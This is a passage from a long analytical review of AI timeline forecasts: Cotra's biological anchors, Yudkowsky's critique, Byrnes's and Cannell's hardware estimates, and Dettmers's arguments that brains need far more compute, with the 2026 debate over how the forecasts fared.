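These figures are from Cotra's draft. Epoch AI's 2022 summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷.

### The lifetime anchor

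A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. This is only about three times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Cotra thought a model trained with the methods of 2020 would need more than a child does, so she moved the median up by a factor of about 1,000, to 10²⁷. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may also start with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a model would have to acquire. Human technology also tends to compare worse with nature in production than in operation. In a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, manufactured objects typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts but used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation. Cotra considered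 a lifetime of learning to be more like making a brain than running one.

She then lowered the probability of compute amounts that companies could already afford. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She reasoned that if a run of that size could have produced a transformative model, some company would have trained one, or at least built something of huge economic value. So she set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, kept probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged, and reduced those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost 10%, and the others lost under 5%.

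What companies had done by 2020 is strong evidence about small amounts of training compute but much weaker evidence about larger amounts. Nobody had spent close to a billion dollars on a single training run by then, so the lack of a transformative model showed only that no company had expected to get one at that price. xAI has since trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and better algorithms than those of 2020.

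Another reason Cotra gave the anchor only 5% was that she saw two ways it could be true, and neither seemed likely. A model at least 10,000 times smaller than her estimate, with horizons of a few seconds, might be enough, but then AI architectures would have to be far more efficient than brains. Or a brain-sized model might learn from vastly less data than the trends implied, but she saw no plausible way to achieve this within a few years. Some researchers told her that a well-ordered course of training would let a model learn the basics quickly and then teach itself efficiently. She didn't find this persuasive, though she told Filan she put some weight on their judgement.

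### The neural network anchors

The three neural network anchors hold 65% of the probability between them. They use the same brain-sized model and differ only in H.

Cotra's example of a short-horizon model is one that answers customer service calls. A developer trains it on internet text, then on transcripts of calls, and then improves it using people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but most of the difficulty lies in producing sensible English, which the developer can check word by word. She thought models like this could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people do. They could transform the whole economy only if skills learned this way carried over to long projects, or if long projects were unnecessary. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for nearly all the compute used in training, and she gave the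 short-horizon anchor a weight of 20%.

Cotra gave medium horizons the most weight, partly because much professional work comes in episodes of hours or days. For example, a venture capitalist studies a company and decides whether to invest, and a doctor or lawyer looks into a new case and gives advice. Cotra also reasoned that if the starting assumption is that meta-learning has a horizon of months, the shortcuts could plausibly reduce it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days. Reducing it to seconds would take a factor of 100,000 to a million.

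Cotra called the long horizon a "naive default" because it leaves out the shortcuts. A developer might have many copies of a model compete and cooperate in a simulated world for years of subjective time, or might let a model spend several subjective years on a theorem or a novel before anyone judges the result. She estimated an 80% chance that this much compute, or less, would be enough.

A run this large could also take too long, as Filan pointed out. A machine doing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra answered that developers can process much of the data in parallel. If a model needs 100 million data points, they can often feed it 100,000 at a time and update it only 1,000 times. She was much less sure that this would work for long horizons, where each data point lasts a year and the model has to process that year in order. The model would have to run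 thousands of times faster than a person for training to finish in a reasonable time.

### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which, as Moravec noted, is too little to list every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore searched among compact sets of instructions for growing brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as those in the neural network anchors but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, about 400,000 times fewer, and so needs correspondingly less data. The horizon is long, at 1 to 32 years, because the model has to acquire abilities that evolution selected over generations.

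Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a model soon. It would do millions of operations per parameter, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and designing it would probably require knowing a lot about how genes build a brain. If it were easy to get good results with so few parameters, researchers would already have done it to save compute. The usual training methods might also fail to find the right recipe.

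Cotra was more sympathetic to another reading, in which the model is an ordinary large network and the genome only indicates how many of its data points need long horizons. But the video game example counts against both readings. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person. If genome size determined the cost, a model that learns games as fast as people do would have cost a few million dollars to train, and researchers had tried and failed to build one.

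### The evolution anchor

The largest anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have done since they appeared. Cotra puts their origin at about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumes about 10²¹ of them were alive at any given time. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10²¹ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

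Cotra thought this much computation would very likely be enough. She estimated that AlphaStar, which played StarCraft at a professional level, took less computation to train than one second of evolution. Engineers could also avoid some of evolution's waste. Populations were as large as their habitats could support, which is probably far larger than the search required, and luck often decided which animals survived. She still kept the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for omissions such as the chemistry inside early nerve cells.

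#### The cost of simulating a world

Cotra counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Animals also evolved in a physical world, and repeating the process would require simulating one. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of the extra compute this would take, which vary enormously. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would be negligible. A blogger who writes as meanderingmoose estimated that simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The compute needed depends on how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work this out and made little progress.

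Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argued that the simulation could take up a significant share of the total compute, although she didn't expect it to be a technological bottleneck given the state of virtual reality. In her discussion of horizon length, Cotra wrote that she expected running an environment to take much less compute than running the model in it. That is reasonable for a model doing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but doubtful for a simulated worm doing 10⁴, since even a crude world that takes a million FLOP/s per worm would raise the total a hundredfold.

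A commenter on the forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replied that nobody will ever have anything close to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the exact figure matters only to people who expect transformative AI to take a very long time. This is right about the near-term forecast, but the anchor's main role is to support Cotra's claim that some finite amount of compute would almost certainly be enough. A requirement of 10⁶⁰ FLOP would undermine that claim.

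#### Worms and sunlight

The nematode is a stand-in, and Cotra said she had not looked into these numbers thoroughly. Estimates of how many nematodes are alive today range from 10²⁰ to 10²², so the total could be ten times higher or lower. Leaving out large-brained animals probably matters less. Today's seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than the worms' 10²⁵, and people did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

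Evolution's computation can also be estimated from energy, without counting worms. Ege Erdil, a researcher whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt build on, converted the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was far too high and used the efficiency of living things instead. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's rate of FLOP per joule, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the rate for the whole human body. They prefer the lower figure as an upper bound, which is a fifth of Cotra's estimate.

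The agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, at the efficiency of a 20-watt brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that would power almost 10⁴⁷ FLOP. So the figure of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP either is based on about a millionth of the sunlight or contains a mistake. If it is based on a millionth, the result is only as reliable as the estimate of that fraction, which may be no easier to estimate than the number of worms.

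#### Luck and inefficiency

Erdil also raised a selection effect. People can only observe an evolutionary history that produced them, so the Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a typical run of evolution might take up to a million times as much computation to produce intelligence. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, argued that evolutionary search is so inefficient that the anchor deserves a weight of 3%.

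Some of these objections concern different quantities. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation that evolution used from the computation that engineers would need to repeat evolution with modern tools. The computation needed to simulate a world counts only toward the second quantity, and anyone who adds it should also subtract what engineers would save with smaller populations and fairer tests.

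### The weights and the resulting dates

The combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude, and its middle depends on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. Most of her critics had not disputed the individual anchors. They had argued either that the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough or that only the amount in the evolution anchor would be, whereas Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach.

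As a check, Cotra weighted all six anchors equally, then tried using only the three neural network anchors. The median hardly moved in either case. This is mildly reassuring about the median, but equal weights considerably changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, the period that mattered most to Open Philanthropy's decisions.

Cotra's 10% for "more than any of these" covers the possibility that training methods would fail at any scale she could estimate. For simplicity, she assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century in that case. She thought 25% would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

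According to Epoch AI, the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These figures depend on assumptions about prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which a later section covers. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. According to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible.

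## The view that missing algorithms, not hardware, are the obstacle

In 1976 John McCarthy told Moravec that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. McCarthy (2007) repeated the view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, writing that the computers of 30 years before were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". By Moravec's figures, a typical AI program of the 1970s ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the brain.

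McCarthy argued that if a program needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers don't understand the mental mechanisms that would do it efficiently. Chess players divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then work out how the parts interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole and made up for it with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in Deep Blue's case. Go depends even more on dividing up the board, and Go programs were still very bad in 2007. McCarthy also reported that most AI researchers thought human-level AI needed fundamentally new ideas, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive.

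Go later supported his view only in part. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, after DeepMind trained neural networks with a lot of compute, without first working out how people divide up a position. Although finding such a program took a lot of compute, a finished game program can be small and take little compute to run. Christiano remarked in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a person. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, found this plausible. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he guessed that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

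### Yudkowsky's argument against brain-based dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known attack on forecasts based on the brain. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which he published in 2021, argues with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy in a dialogue whose lines he mostly made up. He says that the date of AGI depends on three things, and one can write his argument as a condition:

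H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H(t) is the hardware available in year t, K(t) is what researchers know by then about building minds, and R is the compute they need given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when H reaches R. Forecasters have good graphs of H, but they have no good measure of K and know almost nothing about R. R falls as knowledge accumulates, while H rises, so the two should cross at some point, which is a reason to expect AGI eventually but doesn't give a year.

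Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew the law was true couldn't predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum.

#### Brains and computers use computation differently

Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. In his view, comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how each uses it.

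He does name some differences between brains and chips. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at the speed of perception can take at most about 100 sequential steps. A chip can do a billion sequential steps each second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but the reverse often fails because many calculations can't start until earlier ones finish. Precise parts can also imitate noisy ones more efficiently than noisy parts can imitate precise ones. He is therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs.

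Even if he is right, forecasters cannot infer from this how much compute the *first* AGI will use. Yudkowsky says it could use more or less than a brain.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded to the comparison with watts in a forum reply. He would take a power-based forecast seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power, if they had shown insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect, and if they had started to succeed at vision and speech as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation had roughly these properties. This is some evidence for basing forecasts on computation rather than power, though it doesn't show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the right number.

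#### The requirement falls as knowledge grows

Cotra's model does allow for better algorithms. It has the compute requirement halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that a steady discount on one method can't represent the arrival of a different method, and he tests the halving rate on the past:

- With no technique invented after 2017, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute.
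- With the techniques of 2006, they should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.
- With about 50 times the compute, the techniques of 2006 should have been able to reproduce any result of 2021.

He finds all of this hard to believe. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. The best 2007 entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the predictions of 107 models. A modern developer would train one larger model instead, but nobody then had a standard way to get much better results from much more compute.

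These are thought experiments, since Yudkowsky didn't run the old methods. They are still hard to fit into a model with a single halving time, because if deep networks don't train at all, fifty times the compute won't make them train.

#### Earlier dates failed

Yudkowsky takes past failures as evidence that the whole approach of forecasting AI from biological quantities is bad. He cites Moravec, then Kurzweil, then someone on the internet who in about 2006 added up the computation in evolution, got roughly 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was far off. He also cites his own forecast from 1999, when he was a teenager, which gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He thinks each forecaster corrected the previous one's choice of biological quantity but kept the underlying mistake. He also invokes Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters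 always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's estimate of 2050, made in 2020, fits that rule.

This history is weaker than the rest of Yudkowsky's case. The dialogue treats Moravec's 2010 date for hardware as a date for strong AI, and Kurzweil's date hasn't passed. Moravec's 1976 forecast did fail, but the hardware was late as well, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the failure. The best example for Yudkowsky is the Virginia Tech cluster, which had reached Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's speed by 2004. More than twenty years later, nobody has made a machine of that speed think like a person.

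Platt's law also fits the record only loosely. One commenter who plotted past forecasts got a poor match until he dropped every date after 2100, which left a median of 25 years. The popularity of "a few decades" as a forecast doesn't discredit it. Karnofsky pointed out that if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, a 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 was rather good.

### Can the anchors still bound the date?

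Karnofsky accepts much of the criticism in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra describes, that compute probably isn't the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough could make her training runs unnecessary. He uses her estimates to judge which probabilities are defensible.

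| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had forty years to solve problems with data and algorithms. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if they still hadn't developed transformative AI by then. He would normally take that to mean a 60 to 65% chance of success, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay on people who predict transformative AI.

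An upper bound on the compute required answers part of the critique. Suppose that some method known in 2020 would produce transformative AI with 10³⁵ FLOP. Then, leaving aside problems other than compute, transformative AI would arrive no later than the year when someone can afford that much compute. This holds however fast knowledge grows, because better methods can only bring the date forward. The method also doesn't need to resemble a brain.

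Whether the method works does matter, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about it. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He guessed that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would stall not far beyond GPT-3, behaving "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture was a strong contender. Later evidence favours Karnofsky, since developers have gone well past GPT-4 with descendants of the same architecture. But it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's exact guess was right, because developers also added new training methods and nobody has announced a model with Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

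But an upper bound can't show that an early date is unlikely. To say that transformative AI probably won't come by 2036, a forecaster needs some reason to think it *requires* more compute than developers will have by then. Karnofsky conceded this in his forum reply, writing that Cotra's work offers no positive argument to change the minds of people with independent reasons for short timelines. He said his own case against short timelines rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and the burden of proof.

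Cotra expected her method to miss routes to human-level AI that need less compute, and so to give dates that were too late. But she thought other distortions might offset this, so she recommended reading the result as a rough central estimate rather than a bound. Yudkowsky's objection applies almost fully to that reading.

Yudkowsky had called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too high. His imagined opponent replies that an estimate can be predictably too high only if the method behind it would work. Yudkowsky accepts this and splits his claim in two. He argues that brain-based estimates provide very little information about when AI will arrive. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect it sooner.

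### What hardware a brain-like algorithm would need

Yudkowsky doesn't offer a design. Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, an AI writer who has compared the brain with the physical limits of computing, claim more specifically that a learning algorithm like the brain's, once known, could run on hardware people already own.

#### Byrnes: one gaming computer

In January 2023, Byrnes estimated how much compute it would take to run an AI as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming people had already spent a few years making it efficient. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

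He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals in the brain and adjusts it:

1. Carlsmith allows 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses each second. Byrnes thinks the upper end too cautious and takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴.
2. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of them. Byrnes takes 1, because he thinks some of what a synapse does amounts to simple logical operations.
3. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 does about 8.3 × 10¹³.

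Byrnes regards even 10¹⁴ as too high, because it includes the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, while good-enough emulators had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. For brains, he suggests that avoiding such imitation would save perhaps a factor of 100, but he says outright that he isn't justifying the number.

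The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes argues that it holds at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. He does not go as far as Yudkowsky, who has suggested that a superintelligence could run a human-level mind on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold the knowledge a human-level mind needs, and the chip may be too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed.

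A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers. Spikes in the brain are sparse, with most synapses idle at any moment, and a card that has to look up scattered connections may run far below 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is a serious problem for a program that copies the brain's wiring. It may be less serious for one that does the same job in a way that suits the chip. Byrnes has such a program in mind, so his estimate depends on an unknown algorithm.

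#### Cannell: a thousand GPUs for a thousand minds

Cannell similarly estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. He wrote that a single 2021 GPU could do that much arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store a brain-sized network. A developer would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs to store one network. Together, those GPUs could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

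Cannell estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train such a network in about a month or less, for about $1 million. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If 1,000 copies share what they learn, they collect a 32-year-old's 10⁹ seconds of experience in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each copy, the total is 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁶ = 10²⁴ FLOP, which is Cotra's lifetime figure before she raised it. Cannell's estimate depends on the copies learning as much from experience as a child does and pooling it without loss. Cotra thought developers were unlikely to match a child's learning soon.

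Byrnes's and Cannell's estimates of the number of chips needed differ by a factor of about a thousand, and nearly all of the difference comes from their estimates of memory. Cannell counts about 5 bits for each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 10¹⁵ bits in total, which is 10,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes's lower figure could be right if much of the brain's storage is redundant.

Cannell also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how efficient the brain is. Yudkowsky puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum and takes this as a sign that its software is wasteful too. Cannell puts it within about a factor of ten of what is practical for a computer of its size and type, and expects AI to become more like the brain over time. If he is right, the brain is a good guide to how much hardware is required, and knowledge is still what is missing. But a machine can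 use very little energy per operation and still perform far more operations than the task needs, so Cannell's physics argument can't by itself rule out an algorithm that needs far fewer.

Neither estimate shows that anyone is close to finding the algorithm. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the brain's essential design with some trial and error, because he doubts that evolution gave it much intricate detail. This judgement about neuroscience is independent of his hardware figures.

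### Hardware overhang

If this view is right, the world has a *hardware overhang*, meaning it already has more than enough hardware for human-level AI and lacks only the software. The overhang grows as companies make more and better chips. Byrnes cites a report that people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, and he estimates that each could run one human-level mind. Cannell estimated that Nvidia's GPU production in 2021 came to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to some 5 million brains. Because of the memory limit, these would be about 5,000 different networks with 1,000 copies each.

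An overhang would make the arrival of human-level AI more sudden. Nobody would have to build new chips or data centres after the discovery, and by Cannell's figures training would take weeks. There might also be little warning. Systems should approach human level gradually as training runs grow if ability depends mainly on compute, but if it depends on one missing idea, the last system before the discovery could be much less capable than the first one after it.

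On the training view, too, many copies of a human-level system could appear quickly, since hardware that can train a large model can run many copies of it. But with the overhang, almost anyone could produce them. Byrnes worries that regulators could monitor a few giant clusters but not everyone's gaming PC. Some people have argued that inventing AGI sooner would be safer because the overhang would have less time to grow. Byrnes replies that the overhang is already too large for this to matter much.

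The main reason to expect a slower arrival is that first versions tend to be inefficient. The first human-level AI might barely run on the world's largest cluster and need years of improvement before it could run on a gaming PC. Byrnes answers that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might find a much better algorithm and develop it on whatever machines it had. That is possible, but so far the most capable systems have come from developers with very large training budgets.

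Cannell thinks progress from an overhang would slow soon after AI reached human level. If brains are already close to the physical limits of efficiency, engineers have little room left to make hardware more efficient. But electricity is cheap compared with labour. Cannell's agents need about 1 kilowatt each, which costs under $900 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, so developers could expand a long way by using more power.

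### The 2026 dispute over Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky gave few dates for AGI. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, while Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Opinion has since moved much closer to the earlier dates.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the paradigm shift he had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting has not happened. Developers have improved AI mostly by building larger data centres, and the trends Cotra relied on have mostly continued. Alexander finds only two sharp turns in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about. Around 2024, AI systems began to handle much longer tasks after developers let them use more compute while answering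 (*test-time compute*). He calls this important but too small to count as a new paradigm.

Alexander nevertheless thinks that Yudkowsky had a sound argument for a date before 2050. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. So far, deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly.

A reply on the forum LessWrong argues that test-time compute is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Its author estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. If AI improved on schedule with so much less extra training, training compute no longer measures progress as Cotra assumed. A commenter responds that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person to do the task, and that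 developers therefore can't keep increasing it as they did training compute.

The LessWrong author also criticizes the method. Rough estimates work when each guess is slightly wrong, because the errors partly cancel. Multiplying five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two in a random direction typically gives a result that is off by a factor of about five. But one meaningless guess makes the whole product meaningless, and the author thinks that an anchor based mostly on nematodes should have made readers doubt the others.

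Alexander is more convincing about the paradigm. Test-time compute changed how developers spend their compute, but they still train large networks by gradient descent, an approach Yudkowsky had expected to stall. Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than the forecast gave, but progress came by the route he thought less likely. After auditing the forecast's inputs, Alexander concludes that its date was too late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the compute requirement falls as knowledge grows, but it also suggests that forecasters could have measured the fall.

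Neither side can claim its date was right, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. Alexander notes that with updated inputs, a later version of Cotra's model gives 2030, in line with current opinion, though that opinion could also be wrong.

### Observations that would separate the views

The clearest evidence that algorithms, not hardware, were the obstacle would be a new method that reached human level with compute that many people could have afforded years earlier. Cannell's estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is one five-hundredth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. If a small laboratory reached human level with that much compute, hardware would not have been the obstacle. Weaker evidence would be a small system that learns unfamiliar skills about as fast as a person does, even if it knows much less.

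A long stall would be harder to interpret. If developers multiplied their compute by a thousand and their systems stopped improving, they might be missing an idea, or human-level AI might need far more compute still. They could tell which only after a later method succeeded and they saw how much compute it used.

If developers instead reach human level by making present methods larger and somewhat better, no fundamentally new idea was necessary and compute was a large part of the obstacle. Even that wouldn't refute McCarthy's claim, because success with an enormous training run doesn't show that a smaller machine couldn't have reached human level. To test his claim, engineers would have to find out how small a computer can run a working human-level system.

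## The view that human-level AI needs far more computation than we can supply

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher known for methods of running large models on small machines, has argued that the usual estimates of the brain's computation are far too low. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), he wrote that new findings in neuroscience had made Kurzweil's figure obsolete, and that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. McCarthy and Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that good enough software could match a person using less computation than a brain does.

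### Computation inside neurons

Kurzweil counted the signals that cross synapses. Dettmers objected that this treats dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs, as passive cables. Dendrites can produce spikes, which amplify the signals in neighbouring branches and may make the whole neuron fire. Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of neural network that developers then used to recognise images.

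His estimate for the brain is one long product:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × 10,000 × 5 × (50 × 5) × 5 ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

- The brain has 86 billion neurons, and the calculation updates each one 200 times a second.
- Each neuron has 10,000 synapses, and their last five time steps all matter.
- Each neuron also has 50 dendrites with five branches apiece, again over five time steps.

Dettmers's estimate is about a million times Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (the next section covers Carlsmith's range). Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, protein signalling and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

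The fastest supercomputer at the time, China's Tianhe-2, reached 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a benchmark meant to resemble practical work, so computers would have to double in speed about 21 times. Dettmers got 2037 from what he called Moore's law, although that date requires speed to double every year. Doubling every 1.8 years gave 2053, and doubling every three years, the pace at which network links were improving, gave 2078. He leaned towards the slowest pace and thought even a date after 2100 might be about right.

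Byrnes replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies quantities that it should add. Most synapses are not on any given branch, so a simulation doesn't need a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. It can process the 10,000 synapses, then the 250 branches, for about 10,000 calculations instead of 2.5 million. It can also keep a running record of each neuron's state instead of going back over five time steps twice, which reduces the computation by a factor of 25. Most synapses are silent at any moment, which reduces it by roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes's total was about 50,000 times lower. He asked readers not to treat it as his own estimate of the brain's computation, since he meant only to show that 10²¹ doesn't follow from the biology.

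The formula is also inconsistent with other numbers in the same essay. It implies 860 trillion synapses, while Dettmers puts the brain's total at about 10 trillion. More than half of the 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum that, by his account, have about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

Even a correct count would measure only the computation needed to imitate neurons, so Byrnes's point about simulating a pocket calculator applies here. Animals generate steady oscillations with circuits that neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand, but a programmer can write a sine function in one line.

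Dettmers anticipated this sort of answer and called it arrogant, given how little anyone knows about how the brain learns. He accepted that an aeroplane needn't copy a bird in every detail, but asked which details could be left out. He also argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily. That is a good point, but the pressure was to save energy. A cell may need almost no energy for a complicated chemical reaction that a chip would need thousands of operations to reproduce, and the brain may gain little from the reaction's complexity.

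#### Small models that do skilled work

Dettmers's later research provides a partial test. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes adapting an 8-billion-parameter language model in late 2024 to fix reported bugs in real software. He raised its success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of such bugs, from about 0% to 24%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25%. A model of that size needs 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to produce five tokens a second, assuming two operations per parameter per token. That is less than a ten-billionth of his figure for the brain. By January 2026, he and his colleagues could tune a 32-billion-parameter model in a couple of GPU-days so that, on a particular company's code, it would rival or beat the model it learned from.

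If fixing bugs took anywhere near as much computation as he attributes to dendrites, programs this small couldn't do a quarter of the test. Their success doesn't show how much computation the full range of human work requires, since a pocket calculator also outperforms people at arithmetic with almost no computation.

Hardware has also improved faster than he expected, at least in peak speed. By late 2025, developers were starting to use clusters of 100,000 chips. With chips as fast as Nvidia's H800, a cluster of that size peaks at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a tenth of his lower bound. But his dates are based on a stricter measure of practical speed, on which such a cluster would score much lower.

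### Are chips close to their limits?

Ten years later, Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, made a case that doesn't depend on his brain estimate. (He later disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text, working from his dictation.)

He starts from the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but fetching numbers from memory gets much harder with distance. He writes that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to make it useful. He thinks GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then designers have found one-off gains, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

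His other premise is that steady gains in ability take exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, developers could get those gains at a roughly steady cost. Without better chips, the cost has to grow exponentially, so he expected scaling to last one or two more years.

Some of the disagreement is about what AGI means. Dettmers includes physical work in his definition, and argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. That argument doesn't apply to cognitive work. He also reports that the Chinese companies MoonshotAI and Z.ai have reached frontier performance without many resources. If so, better methods can still make up for a good deal of hardware, and an end to chip improvements would have less effect on when human-level AI arrives. He would answer that research has diminishing returns too, and that the transformer, the design behind today's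 language models, is already close to the physical optimum.

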